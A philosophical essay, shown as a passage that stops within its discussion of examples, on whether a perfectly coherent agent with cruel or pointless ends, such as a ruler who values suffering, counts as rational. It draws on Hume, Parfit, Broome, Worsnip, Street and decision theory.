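# Whether a Perfectly Coherent Agent with Monstrous or Arbitrary Ends Can Be Rational

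## The question and the ideas it rests on

Practical rationality is rationality in wanting, intending and acting, rather than in believing. Almost all philosophers accept that a person is irrational if she wants to catch a train, knows she must leave now and stays on the sofa. They disagree about whether she can also be irrational in what she wants for its own sake, or whether rationality requires only that her beliefs, ends and intentions fit together.

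Consider a ruler who tortures people because he values their suffering. He makes no factual mistakes, and he knows how much his victims suffer and how his cruelty will harm him. He takes effective means to his ends. None of his aims conflict, and when he works out everything his values imply, he finds nothing he wants to change. The philosopher Sharon Street, who defends the possibility of such people, calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. Nearly everyone will agree that the ruler is evil. The question is whether his reasoning is also flawed. Any flaw is hard to locate, because the description rules out false belief, bad planning and inner conflict. But if there is none, a person can reason flawlessly and still devote his life to torture, which many people find impossible to accept.

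### Hume on what counts as a failure of reason

David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Book 2, Part 3, Section 3, is the classic source for the view that nothing is wrong with the ruler's reasoning. Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning either establishes relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and if he cared about neither, the total would not move him to act. The impulse comes from a "passion", Hume's broad word for desires and emotions, and reasoning only directs it, which is why he calls reason "the slave of the passions".

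Hume adds an argument about truth. To contradict reason is to fail to match the facts, as a belief does when it misrepresents the world. A passion cannot fail in this way because it does not represent anything. Being angry is a state a person is in, much like being thirsty or more than five foot high. Hume concludes that a passion cannot contradict reason. It is therefore "not contrary to reason", in his view, to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good.

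Hume allows two loose senses in which people may call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person acting on it may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not achieve the end. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it is not. The ruler makes neither error, and even when someone does, Hume says, strictly it is the judgement that is unreasonable and not the passion.

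Hume writes that where a preference involves no false belief and no unsuitable means, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it". This stops short of calling such preferences rational, so the modern claim that a coherent agent is thereby a rational one goes further than Hume does. But he is more lenient than his successors in one respect. He lists errors of judgement, and does not require preferences to fit with one another or with the agent's own view of what is best. Many present-day theorists would call a person incoherent if she believes she has most reason to choose one thing but chooses another.

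Hume's short list also needs correcting. Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, points out that false beliefs can be rational. Someone who believes on good grounds, but wrongly, that a medicine will cure him is not irrational to want it. Replacing "false belief" with "irrational belief" does not help. Parfit imagines a man who wants to smoke only because he thinks it will protect his health, on the evidence of a neighbour who smoked until the age of 100. The belief is foolish, but given the belief, the desire makes sense. If he had wanted to smoke because he believed, on excellent evidence, that it would damage his health, his desire would have been irrational even though his belief was rational. So the rationality of a desire depends on what the person believes, not on whether the belief is rational. Parfit grants that a follower of Hume can easily accept this correction for desires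 for means. But it does not help with the ruler, whose desire for suffering does not rest on a belief that suffering leads to anything else.

### Ends, reasons and motives

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. People often want one thing for the sake of another, in long chains. In one of Parfit's examples, a person wants medical treatment to restore his health, wants health to finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it to win posthumous fame. If he wants the fame for its own sake, it is his final end. What is a final end for one person may be a means for another. Parfit describes a power-hungry politician who basks in the sun for enjoyment, but wants the enjoyment only because his doctor has warned him that overwork will ruin his health and so his career.

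If the ruler tortured people only to keep his subjects obedient, evidence that terror causes revolt would count against the torture by his own standards, and Hume could agree that he was making a mistake. The difficult case is a ruler who wants suffering as a final end. Evidence about the effects of suffering cannot show that he has chosen the wrong means, because he does not want it as a means to anything else.

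A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude. It differs from a motive, which explains why someone acted. Parfit illustrates the difference with a case that also appears in his earlier paper *Reasons and motivation* (1997). A hotel guest falsely believes that the building is on fire and jumps into the canal. His belief explains the jump, but nothing counts in favour of jumping, so he has no normative reason to do it, though he thinks he does. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, there is a strong normative reason against jumping, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know about it.

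Given the guest's belief, jumping may have been rational, even though he had no reason to jump. One can also have most reason to do something that it would be irrational to do. If a dangerous treatment would save your life but you have no idea of this, you have most reason to take it, yet taking it would be irrational. Parfit explains that reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of an act or desire depends on the agent's beliefs. He holds that when someone knows all the relevant facts, what it is rational for him to do is also what he has most reason to do. This is why the ruler's knowledge matters so much to the example. A misinformed torturer might resemble the guest, doing what would have made sense had his beliefs been true. The ruler is not misinformed, so only his ends are left to assess.

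Whether he has any reason to stop depends on where reasons come from. Subjectivists hold that all reasons for action depend on the agent's desires or values. In a simple version, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it might help fulfil one of her present desires. In a more refined version, she has a reason if and only if she would be motivated to do it if she knew the relevant facts and deliberated about them. Objectivists hold that some reasons come from features of an act or outcome, such as its being painful, whatever the agent desires. Parfit goes further and holds that desires never provide reasons. Subjectivism doesn't imply that all reasons are selfish, because, as Richard Yetter Chappell notes in *Parfit's Ethics*, people can care about much besides their own interests and can also fail to care about their own interests.

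In ordinary life subjectivists and objectivists are hard to tell apart, because most people mostly want things worth having. If a friend is in pain and you want to help, both will say that you have a reason to help. The subjectivist thinks you have this reason because you want to help, while the objectivist thinks you have it because your friend is in pain. In Parfit's view, their deeper disagreement is about reasons to have desires in the first place. A subjectivist can say that you have a reason to want one thing because it leads to another thing you want. But she cannot say that you have a reason to want something for its own sake, because that reason would have to come from your wanting it, and a desire cannot supply the reason for itself. An objectivist thinks that the nature of suffering gives people a reason to want it to end. On this view, the suffering of the ruler's victims gives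 him a reason to stop, even if no amount of reflection would make him care about them.

### Coherence and reasonableness

The word "rational" is ambiguous. In a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, Jonathan Way (2022) says that a person is substantively rational when she responds correctly to normative reasons, and structurally rational, or coherent, when her attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference. Someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, and does not intend to get on her bike is structurally irrational. Someone who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have attitudes that fit together. People criticise him for responding poorly to strong reasons against the bet, which is a substantive failing. Substantive rationality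 is also commonly called reasonableness.

We can recognize incoherence without a theory of what is worth doing. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but each can see that he should not hold both. Judging the gambler, by contrast, requires facts about his situation and a view about what those facts count in favour of.

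A case that Stephen Darwall devised in 1983 shows why the distinction between being coherent and responding to reasons matters for wicked ends. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Something is wrong with Jo's practical thinking, but Darwall holds that it is a failure of coherence, which implies nothing about what she has reason to do. She could restore coherence by giving up the murder. If her incoherence instead showed that she was failing to respond to a reason, then her murderous plan must have given her a reason to pick up the cleaver, and people could create strong reasons for atrocities just by setting out to commit them.

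Unlike Jo, the ruler has no such clash. But by the same argument, his matching means to ends does not show that he has any reason to torture anyone. A philosopher can call him rational, in the sense of coherent, without granting that anything counts in favour of cruelty.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The problem can now be stated exactly.

1. Ideal coherence suffices for rationality.
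2. An ideally coherent agent could have monstrous or absurd ends.
3. Such an agent is not rational.

If the ruler is possible and ideally coherent, and ideal coherence is enough for rationality, then he is rational. This contradicts the claim that nobody with his ends is rational. So at least one of these claims must be false, unless "rational" means different things in them.

Each of these claims has some support. Many of the clearest cases of practical irrationality are cases of incoherence, and a charge of incoherence relies only on the person's own attitudes. The requirements of coherence are also largely formal, applying to attitudes whatever their content, so it is hard to see how they could exclude cruelty in particular. The possibility claim requires only that such an agent could exist, and he need not be human or likely to exist. The judgement that he is not rational is perhaps most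 natural when his ends are absurd. Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and many people would call him crazy.

Parfit and Chappell deny that coherence is enough for rationality. Chappell points out that the man in the Tuesday example could make his attitudes less arbitrary by ceasing to care about future agony on any day. He would then be more consistent, but he would be making a larger mistake. Chappell says such consistency might only make a person "more consistently irrational".

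Others deny that the ruler could be fully coherent. Kantians have argued that immorality always involves a conflict among the agent's own attitudes, so that a ruler who thought everything through would have to give up his cruelty. They have to say which of his attitudes conflict without assuming that he already cares about other people.

One can also accept that the agent is rational. Philippa Foot accepted this of the man who sees no reason to obey moral rules. She wrote in 1972 that he "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and she reserved "irrational" for people who in some way defeat their own purposes.

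The remaining response is that the claims use "rational" in two different senses. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip defend the view that coherence (structural rationality) and reasonableness (substantive rationality) are distinct kinds of rationality. Worsnip applies this view to wrongdoing in *Immorality and Irrationality*, where he holds that gross immorality involves substantive irrationality, except in cases of blameless ignorance, but need not involve structural irrationality. If "rational" means coherent, the ruler is rational and the third claim is false. If it means responsive to reasons, coherence is not enough and the first claim is false. Separating the two senses removes the contradiction but doesn't settle the underlying dispute, because Worsnip's verdict that the ruler is substantively irrational depends on there being reasons against cruelty that hold whatever the ruler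 wants, and a subjectivist will deny that there are any.

### Four verdicts on the ruler

People who condemn the ruler may mean that he is incoherent, that he is unreasonable, that he has reason to act otherwise, or that he acts wrongly. People often make these judgments together, and their arguments about him go wrong when they treat support for one as support for another.

Jo is incoherent because she does not intend to use the cleaver, but nobody would think better of her morally if she picked it up. The gambler may be unreasonable without wronging anyone. A person can also have reason to act otherwise without being unreasonable. If the fish on your plate contains salmonella and you have no way of knowing, you have a decisive reason not to eat it, but eating it is not irrational. A reason to act otherwise is not always decisive, because other reasons can outweigh it.

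Worsnip describes a case in which someone acts wrongly without being incoherent. Ben strongly desires to avoid doing anything wrong. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Ben knows about the suffering but believes, without justification, that it carries little moral weight, and he eats meat. In at least one sense he is not irrational, since his conduct fits his own view of morality. Even a subjectivist should grant that Ben has a reason to abstain, because he wants to avoid wrongdoing and we are supposing that eating meat is wrong. So a subjectivist can't explain why he is not irrational by saying that he has no such reason. A better explanation is that Ben is coherent, even though he fails to respond to a reason he has.

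Foot's argument shows how one verdict can be mistaken for another. She compared morality with etiquette. The rule that one answers a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who do not care about it, but it may give them no reason to comply. She thought the same of moral rules. In Worsnip's reconstruction, her argument has two premises. The first is that if moral requirements gave everyone reasons, it would be irrational to violate them. The second is that it is not always irrational to violate them. The first premise is plausible only if "irrational" means unresponsive to reasons. Foot supports the second by arguing that a wrongdoer need not defeat his own purposes, which is a point about coherence. Because the premises use "irrational" in different senses, the conclusion that moral requirements do not give everyone reasons does not follow.

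Worsnip finds the same slip in Bernard Williams, who thought it sensible to call a man cruel or selfish but "bluff" to insist he was also irrational. I think Worsnip is right about both arguments as he presents them.

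## What coherence among attitudes requires

The ruler who values suffering for its own sake is coherent only if he meets all the requirements that philosophers place on combinations of beliefs, intentions and preferences. Philosophers dispute the wording of some and doubt whether others are genuine requirements, but the main ones are precise enough to check his attitudes against.

### Beliefs and intentions

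The simplest requirement is consistency of belief. An agent must not believe something and also believe that it is false. The ruler would break this requirement if he believed both that a prisoner had confessed and that the prisoner had not.

Intentions must be consistent too. According to *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023), an agent must not intend to do one thing, intend to do another, and believe that she will not or cannot do both. Someone who intends to spend Saturday in Rome and also intends to spend it in the Alps is incoherent if she knows she can't do both, but not if she merely feels drawn to both places. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust (2023) describes a case that this wording leaves open. Michelle plans to visit each of twenty cathedrals, although she can afford to visit only nineteen and expects at least one to be closed. No two of her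 intentions conflict, so she does not break the requirement as worded, yet she knows she will not carry out all of them. One response is that intentions come in degrees, and that Michelle only partly intends each visit.

An agent violates the requirement of means-end coherence if she intends an end, believes that she will not achieve it unless she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. In *A constitutive account of ‘rationality requires’*, Fink gives the example of someone who intends to fly to Rome and believes that she must buy a ticket, but does not intend to buy one. The word "now" matters because she is not incoherent if she believes that she can leave the decision about the ticket until next week and still fly.

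Enkrasia is intending to do what one believes one ought to do. Heinzelmann, in *Rationality is not coherence*, quotes the philosopher John Broome's 2013 version, which requires that a person intend to do something if she believes that she herself ought to do it and that it is up to her whether she does. A dieter who believes that she ought to skip dessert, and that the choice is hers, violates the requirement if she does not intend to skip it. The "ought" is based on everything that bears on the choice, so the requirement does not apply to someone who believes only that the law or good manners require something.

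So the ruler can agree that morality forbids torture without violating enkrasia, provided he does not believe that he ought, all things considered, to stop. A torturer would violate it if he believed that he ought to stop but did not intend to, and would violate it equally if he believed that he ought to torture but was too squeamish to form the intention.

### Wide and narrow scope

Philosophers state the means-end requirement in two forms, which differ in where they put the words "rationality requires".

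- Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, then rationality requires you to intend the means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

The narrow-scope form of the means-end requirement says that someone who has an end and believes a means is necessary for it must intend that means. Under the wide-scope form, she must avoid having the end and the belief without intending the means. She can do this by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief.

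Jo intends to murder Jay but does not intend to use the cleaver she believes she needs. If the requirement has narrow scope, rationality requires her to intend to use the cleaver, but if it has wide scope, it does not, because she could abandon the murder instead. Broome makes the parallel point about enkrasia. He finds it implausible that merely coming to believe, perhaps falsely, that you ought to do something really requires you to do it. The wide-scope form avoids this result because "rationality requires that if A, then B" and "A" do not together imply "rationality requires B". Broome is closely associated with this form, but he credits Jonathan Dancy with finding it first.

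However, the wide-scope form does not favour the decent option, since Jo becomes coherent by fetching the cleaver just as surely as by sparing Jay. Defenders of narrow scope also have a reply. Niko Kolodny accepts narrow-scope requirements but denies that we necessarily have any reason to comply with them. On his view, the fact that rationality requires Jo to intend to use the cleaver is no reason to use it.

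A wide-scope requirement avoids requiring the ruler to intend wicked means only if his wicked end is not necessary. Broome accepts that if A is necessary, and rationality requires that if A then B, then rationality requires B. He treats past events as necessary in this sense, since nobody can now change them. If the ruler's end were as fixed as the past, rationality would require him to intend the wicked means. But an end can be stable without being necessary, since the ruler may be able to give up his end even though he never will.

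### Preferences

In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts a definition common among economists, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A over B. He adds that the definition needs adjusting to allow for indifference. The best-known requirement on preferences is transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, must prefer A to C.

In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip imagines a philosopher deciding how to spend Saturday. He prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can write it in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because choosing television over the homeless would be callous. But because he has had a long week, he prefers television to the article, so his preferences form a cycle.

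A trader could exploit him with what decision theorists call a money pump. Suppose he has £100, plans to watch television, and would pay £1 to exchange any option for one he prefers. He pays £1 to volunteer instead, another £1 to swap volunteering for the article, and a third to swap the article for television. He is now back to his original plan, with £97. After thirty-three rounds he has £1 left.

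He might see what was coming and refuse the first offer, but then he would be keeping a plan that he would rather pay to change. The argument also assumes that he prefers more money to less, but not that money or anything else is worth wanting. If he cared nothing for money, the trader could charge him in something he did care about. So if the argument works, it shows that he fails by his own standards.

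Expected utility theory extends the idea to risky choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four axioms on them.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good in her eyes as B.
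- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to one that gives B with the same probability, and otherwise C.

They proved that if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, notes that such a person acts *as if* she were maximizing expected utility. She need not do any sums, and utility in this sense is a number that represents her preferences, not a measure of happiness or welfare.

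An agent's utilities are derived from the agent's choices. Suppose that the ruler prefers torturing a prisoner to imprisoning him, and prefers imprisoning him to releasing him. We can assign torture a utility of 1 and release a utility of 0. These endpoints are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If the ruler is indifferent between certain imprisonment and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of torture and a 60 per cent chance of release, imprisonment has a utility of 0.4. The axioms then constrain his other choices. For example, he must prefer an even chance of torture or release, which has an expected utility of 0.5, to certain imprisonment.

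Now take someone who reverses every one of his preferences.

| Outcome for the prisoner | Utility for the ruler | Utility for his opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | 1 | 0 |
| Imprisonment | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Release | 0 | 1 |

If the ruler satisfies the axioms, so does someone with the opposite preferences. Any assignment of numbers to these outcomes would yield preferences that satisfy the axioms, because they limit how a person's preferences fit together without determining which outcomes the person prefers. They also apply only to preferences held at a single time, so if someone's preference about a future pain reverses as the day approaches, that change alone does not violate them.

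Some of the axioms are contentious as requirements of coherence. Someone who cannot compare two careers violates completeness because she lacks a preference between them, not because her preferences conflict. Many theorists also reject independence. The ruler already passes the test with both axioms included, and would still pass if either were dropped.

### What makes attitudes incoherent

Daoust counts at least twenty-five proposed requirements of this kind, from traditions as different as decision theory and Aristotelian ethics. Broome says he knows no general method for identifying the genuine ones and has to rely largely on intuition. Intuition may be a poor guide when someone proposes a new requirement that cruelty would violate, so it would help to know what makes attitudes incoherent in general.

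Philosophers have argued, using cases like the money pump, that people who violate transitivity, consistency of belief or the rules of probability are exposed to a sure loss. But, as Daoust points out, nobody has shown that a person who breaks enkrasia or means-end coherence is open to exploitation. The traveller who never buys her ticket, for example, may stay at home and keep her money. Exposure to a sure loss may therefore not explain every kind of incoherence.

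Worsnip looks instead at which attitudes people can keep once they are aware of having them. On his account, attitudes are jointly incoherent if any agent who holds them is disposed to give up at least one when they are fully transparent to her, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes. Attitudes are transparent to her when she knows and consciously believes that she has them, without self-deception or a divided mind. She need not realise that they break a requirement.

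Suppose your friend's partner is cheating on her. You intend to tell her and believe that the only way to do so is to phone her today, but you don't intend to phone. You could end up in this state by never thinking about the intention and the belief together, perhaps because the call would be awkward. But if you announced that you definitely intend to tell her, that you must phone today to do it, and that you have no intention of phoning, people would think you were joking. Worsnip's explanation is that someone who could knowingly remain in this state would not really intend to tell her friend, but would only wish to.

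The ruler's cruelty is coherent by this test. He knows that his victims are in agony, and he wants them to be. Nothing in the nature of knowledge or desire makes this combination hard for every agent to sustain, and human sadists do sustain it.

Weakness of will is a harder case for Worsnip, because people can think clearly that they ought to give most of their earnings to charity and still not intend to. He concludes that incoherence comes in degrees. The disposition to revise is weaker here than in the phone call case, so the attitudes are less incoherent, but still somewhat so.

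*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* raises a different objection. When people notice that they hold contradictory beliefs, they reason their way out of the contradiction rather than just finding that one belief fades, apparently because they see that the beliefs cannot both be true. If people are disposed to revise their beliefs because they see the incoherence, that disposition cannot also explain why the beliefs are incoherent.

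Daoust's objection is empirical. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate with a history of political activism. Most participants thought it more likely that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. More than 80 per cent made the mistake even when they compared only these two statements. Worsnip cannot reply that they failed to notice the error, since transparency does not require noticing it. He could say that the rules of probability are not requirements of coherence, but many philosophers think they are. He does have a partial reply, because a ranking given once in an experiment doesn't show how long someone could sustain it on reflection.

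The rival account in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* starts from the idea that attitudes can fit the world or fail to. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the agent carries it out. The account applies to lists of some of the attitudes that a person has and lacks at a given time. Such a list is coherent if and only if there is a logically possible world in which every attitude on it is satisfied and the list still describes her correctly.

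Contradictory beliefs are incoherent because no possible world makes both true. The case of the traveller without a ticket is subtler. In some possible worlds, she flies to Rome and it is true that she will not fly unless she now intends to buy a ticket. But she intends to buy one in all of those worlds, so a list of attitudes on which she lacks that intention does not describe her in any of them. The account also covers circular preferences, if preferring one thing to another involves judging it better. The philosopher with the free Saturday would then judge the article better than volunteering, volunteering better than television, and television better than the article, and no ranking of the three makes all those judgements true.

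Enkrasia is harder to fit into this account. It is possible that you ought to apologise and don't, so believing that you ought to apologise while intending not to counts as coherent. The paper offers two responses. One is to deny that enkrasia is a requirement of coherence. The other is to hold that believing you ought to do something already involves intending to do it, so someone who believes they ought to apologise but intends not to has contradictory intentions.

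The ruler is coherent on this account too, since his victims can suffer as he intends while all his beliefs are true. This holds even if preferring their suffering involves judging it better and suffering is necessarily worse, because the account requires only logical possibility, and the thought that suffering is better contains no contradiction. A stricter account could count believing necessary falsehoods about value as incoherent. The ruler would then be incoherent, but only because the definition of coherence included a view about what is good, and everyone who is honestly mistaken about such matters would be incoherent too.

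Daoust doubts that a single property unites all the requirements, and suggests that some may rest on avoiding sure losses while others have a different source. He also distinguishes these requirements from a stronger notion, common in ethics and epistemology, on which attitudes are coherent only if they support one another. Someone who believes that she has a cat, that John is Canadian and that the President is in New York breaks no requirement, even though none of these beliefs supports another. A taste for cruelty unconnected with anything else in the ruler's outlook might count against his coherence by the stronger standard but not by the weaker one, and anyone who argues from the stronger standard has to explain why a rational person must meet it.

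### Can the requirements conflict?

If the requirements of coherence conflict for someone, that person cannot be fully coherent. Heinzelmann argues that such conflicts occur. Her first example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter to appease a goddess. He believes both that he ought, all things considered, to sacrifice her and that he ought, all things considered, not to. These beliefs do not contradict each other in the way that "I ought to" and "it is not the case that I ought to" would. But while he holds both, enkrasia requires him to intend to sacrifice her and to intend not to, and rationality forbids contradictory intentions.

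In the second example, a dieter believes that she ought to skip dessert, but at lunchtime she gives in and orders it for a banquet that evening. Changing the order would offend her host, so she also believes that she ought not to reconsider. Another of Broome's requirements, Persistence of Intention, says that one must either keep an intention or reconsider it, unless something cancels it. Since she cannot undo having formed the intention at lunchtime, she must intend to have dessert or reconsider. But Enkrasia requires her to intend to skip dessert and not to reconsider.

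Both people could escape by giving up a belief. Heinzelmann replies that they may be unable to, or that their evidence may support the beliefs. She adds that it would be cruel for a theory of rationality to require Agamemnon to stop believing that his situation is as bad as it is. She thinks this favours understanding rationality as response to reasons. Broome has accepted that some agents in such situations cannot be rational, but does not think this undermines his theory.

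The examples are weaker as evidence that the requirements of coherence conflict with one another. Agamemnon can satisfy the requirements on his intentions and beliefs together unless he must also keep both beliefs. A requirement to keep them because his evidence supports them looks like a requirement to respond to reasons, rather than one of coherence. The examples do show that a person may have to give up a well-supported belief to become coherent. The ruler does not face this problem, because he does not believe that he ought to stop.

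### What "ideal" adds

A person can satisfy every requirement so far and still be badly mistaken. Broome gives his own tooth-brushing as an example. He prefers to brush thoroughly because he believes this is good for his teeth, although his dentist has been hinting that it wears them out. This preference is coherent, but if the dentist is right, a well-informed Broome would not have it.

Ideal coherence therefore adds two things to full coherence. The ruler has both, since he makes no relevant factual mistakes and has worked out everything his values imply. Ordinary coherence does not require working out every implication. On the joint-satisfiability account, someone who believes that p and that if p then q can coherently have no belief about q if she doesn't care whether q is true. Fink treats full coherence as a maximum that people can fall short of by different amounts, and most people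 fall well short.

Sharon Street holds that an agent's reasons follow from her own values, and in a 2008 paper she explains what valuing involves. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately but does not realise that she must take a plane. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* sets out Street's view that the woman has, by her own lights, a reason to take a plane, although she is unaware of it. This is because, for Street, judging that one has reason to pursue an end is in part judging that one has reason to take the necessary means, whatever they are.

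If the woman knew that she had to take a plane to get to Rome and still judged, with full awareness, that she had no reason to take one, Street would say that she had not really judged that she had conclusive reason to go. Someone who knowingly sees no reason to take the necessary means does not value the end. A person who admits that she has a reason to take the means, but fails to do so through weakness or fear, can still value the end.

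A coherent eccentric must therefore see some reason to take the steps his ends require. If the ruler could go on torturing people only by emptying his treasury, he would have to see some reason to empty it. Someone who claimed to value cruelty above all else, but saw no reason to take any of the steps it required, would not be a counterexample, because he would not have the value he claimed.

When genuine values conflict, Street gives priority to the more deeply held. Suppose a person judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long and healthy life. If the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic, the second judgement prevails because so many of her other values support it. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* objects that this does not always resolve the conflict. Suppose someone judges both that she ought to have the soup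 rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Neither judgement is deep, and on Street's view each prevents the other from being genuine, so she seems to have no reason to eat either, which is hard to believe if both are perfectly good. However, this objection concerns Street's account of people whose judgements are confused, so it does not apply to the ruler, whose judgements are coherent.

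### The traveller and the description of outcomes

Whether someone's preferences violate transitivity depends on how one describes the outcomes. Mamou takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a large apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. Offered the small apple and the large one, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a circle, but few people would call her irrational. Taking the large apple and leaving her host a small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving an orange.

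Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that this sort of redescription threatens to empty transitivity of content. Mamou reconstructs the argument, which concerns a traveller called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He denies that this is a circle. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would look cowardly, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. So he distinguishes four outcomes, which he ranks from best to worst:

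1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down mountaineering

This ranking is transitive, but the same device works on any circle of preferences. If each outcome is described partly by the alternative that the person turned down, Maurice's three choices involve six outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice, so transitivity does not constrain his choices. The philosopher in the money pump example could also use the device to insist that television after rejecting the article is not what he had at the start, and that he got something for his £3.

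Nobody could ever offer Maurice a choice between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering. Even if transitivity still governs how he compares the two, he can always adopt a preference between them that completes a consistent ranking, as long as any preference is allowed.

Broome sees two ways to restore content to transitivity. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction between outcomes, but require a rational person to be indifferent between them unless they differ in that way. On either proposal, Maurice is irrational if the prospect of looking cowardly is not a difference that can justify a preference.

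The person Broome calls a moderate Humean cannot accept either proposal, because she thinks that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. If Maurice must be indifferent between two ways of staying at home, then preferring one to the other is irrational in itself. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either allow every pattern of preference among options a person could actually face or stop being a Humean.

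James Dreier's reply, as Mamou reports it, is that Maurice's preferences are rational if he cares about how going mountaineering compares with the particular alternative of staying at home. If he has not noticed that his preferences form a circle, or has noticed and does not care, he is irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. Mamou objects that for some people this test examines the wrong distinction. Mauricette makes the same three choices, but only because Rome makes her homesick when she knows that she could have stayed at home. She sees going to Rome as two different outcomes, so she may fail Dreier's test while being perfectly reasonable. To cover her, the test would have to examine every distinction that an agent might draw.

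Mamou's own defence is that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. The correct description of Maurice's choice has four outcomes if looking cowardly matters to him and three if it doesn't. Choosing between these descriptions is a task for some other theory, and the moderate Humean's claim applies only after someone has chosen. This defends the mathematics better than it defends the Humean, because her claim was about which people are rational, and she cannot apply it to Maurice until she knows which description is correct. Mamou grants that the Humean might still fail at the stage of choosing a description.

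So coherence is not purely formal, if that means we can judge it from a pattern of choices alone. We also need to know which differences the agent cares about, but not necessarily which are worth caring about. A Humean can therefore call someone incoherent if her preferences form a cycle without her noticing, but not if she sincerely cares about the difference that breaks the cycle, however trivial it is. Broome can say that the difference is too trivial to justify a preference, and the day of the week on which a pain falls might be another such difference.

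But Broome's proposals do less to show that cruel preferences are irrational. They restrict which differences may justify a preference, but do not by themselves settle which option must be preferred. The difference between torturing a prisoner and releasing him is large enough to justify a preference. The ruler sees that the difference is important and prefers the wrong option. Calling that irrational would require a principle about which option to prefer, and neither transitivity nor Broome's revision of it supplies one.

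## Coherent agents with pointless, self-destructive or cruel ends

A torturer's preferences can satisfy the axioms of expected utility as well as anyone's, so philosophers who think some ends are irrational in themselves need another argument. They have mostly used examples, in which they describe someone with coherent beliefs and plans but an end that almost nobody shares, and ask whether anything is wrong with his thinking. Of the five examples that recur in the debate, three involve pointless ends, one involves an end that kills the person who has it, and one involves the suffering of other people.

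### Grass, mud and radios

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls described the grass counter, a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on neat lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose after careful deliberation with full information, and he used the example to test this view. We might suspect that the man counts grass to avoid other people, but if he really enjoys only counting and nobody can change this, Rawls accepts that a rational plan for him will centre on counting. *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination* (Shemmer 2013) cites this verdict as evidence that such examples do not convince everyone.

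The man enjoys counting, so his end is less pointless than it first seems. Even someone who thinks that desires never provide reasons can say that the man has a reason to count, since pleasure is worth having. Sharon Street's version does not mention pleasure. Her character Ann values counting blades of grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street holds that Ann still has a reason to buy one, because that reason follows from what she values.

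Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, broadly accept this but correct a detail. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and how to add up the previous days' counts, not about herself and her reasons, so she concludes with a plan, "to buy a calculator", rather than the claim that she has a reason to buy one. On one version of their account, Ann ought to buy a calculator if she buys one in every possible world in which her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans. This doesn't depend on whether counting is worthwhile, so the same conclusion would follow if Ann planned to make people suffer and needed a calculator for that.

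The saucer of mud example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She invites anyone who thinks a person can want anything whatever to tell someone, "I want a saucer of mud", and, if asked what for, to reply that he doesn't want it for anything but just wants it. A listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in the mud, perhaps by asking whether it symbolized something or delighted him. Anscombe uses the example to show that there are limits to what a person can want, and that we do not yet understand the man's want if he has no answer to such questions.

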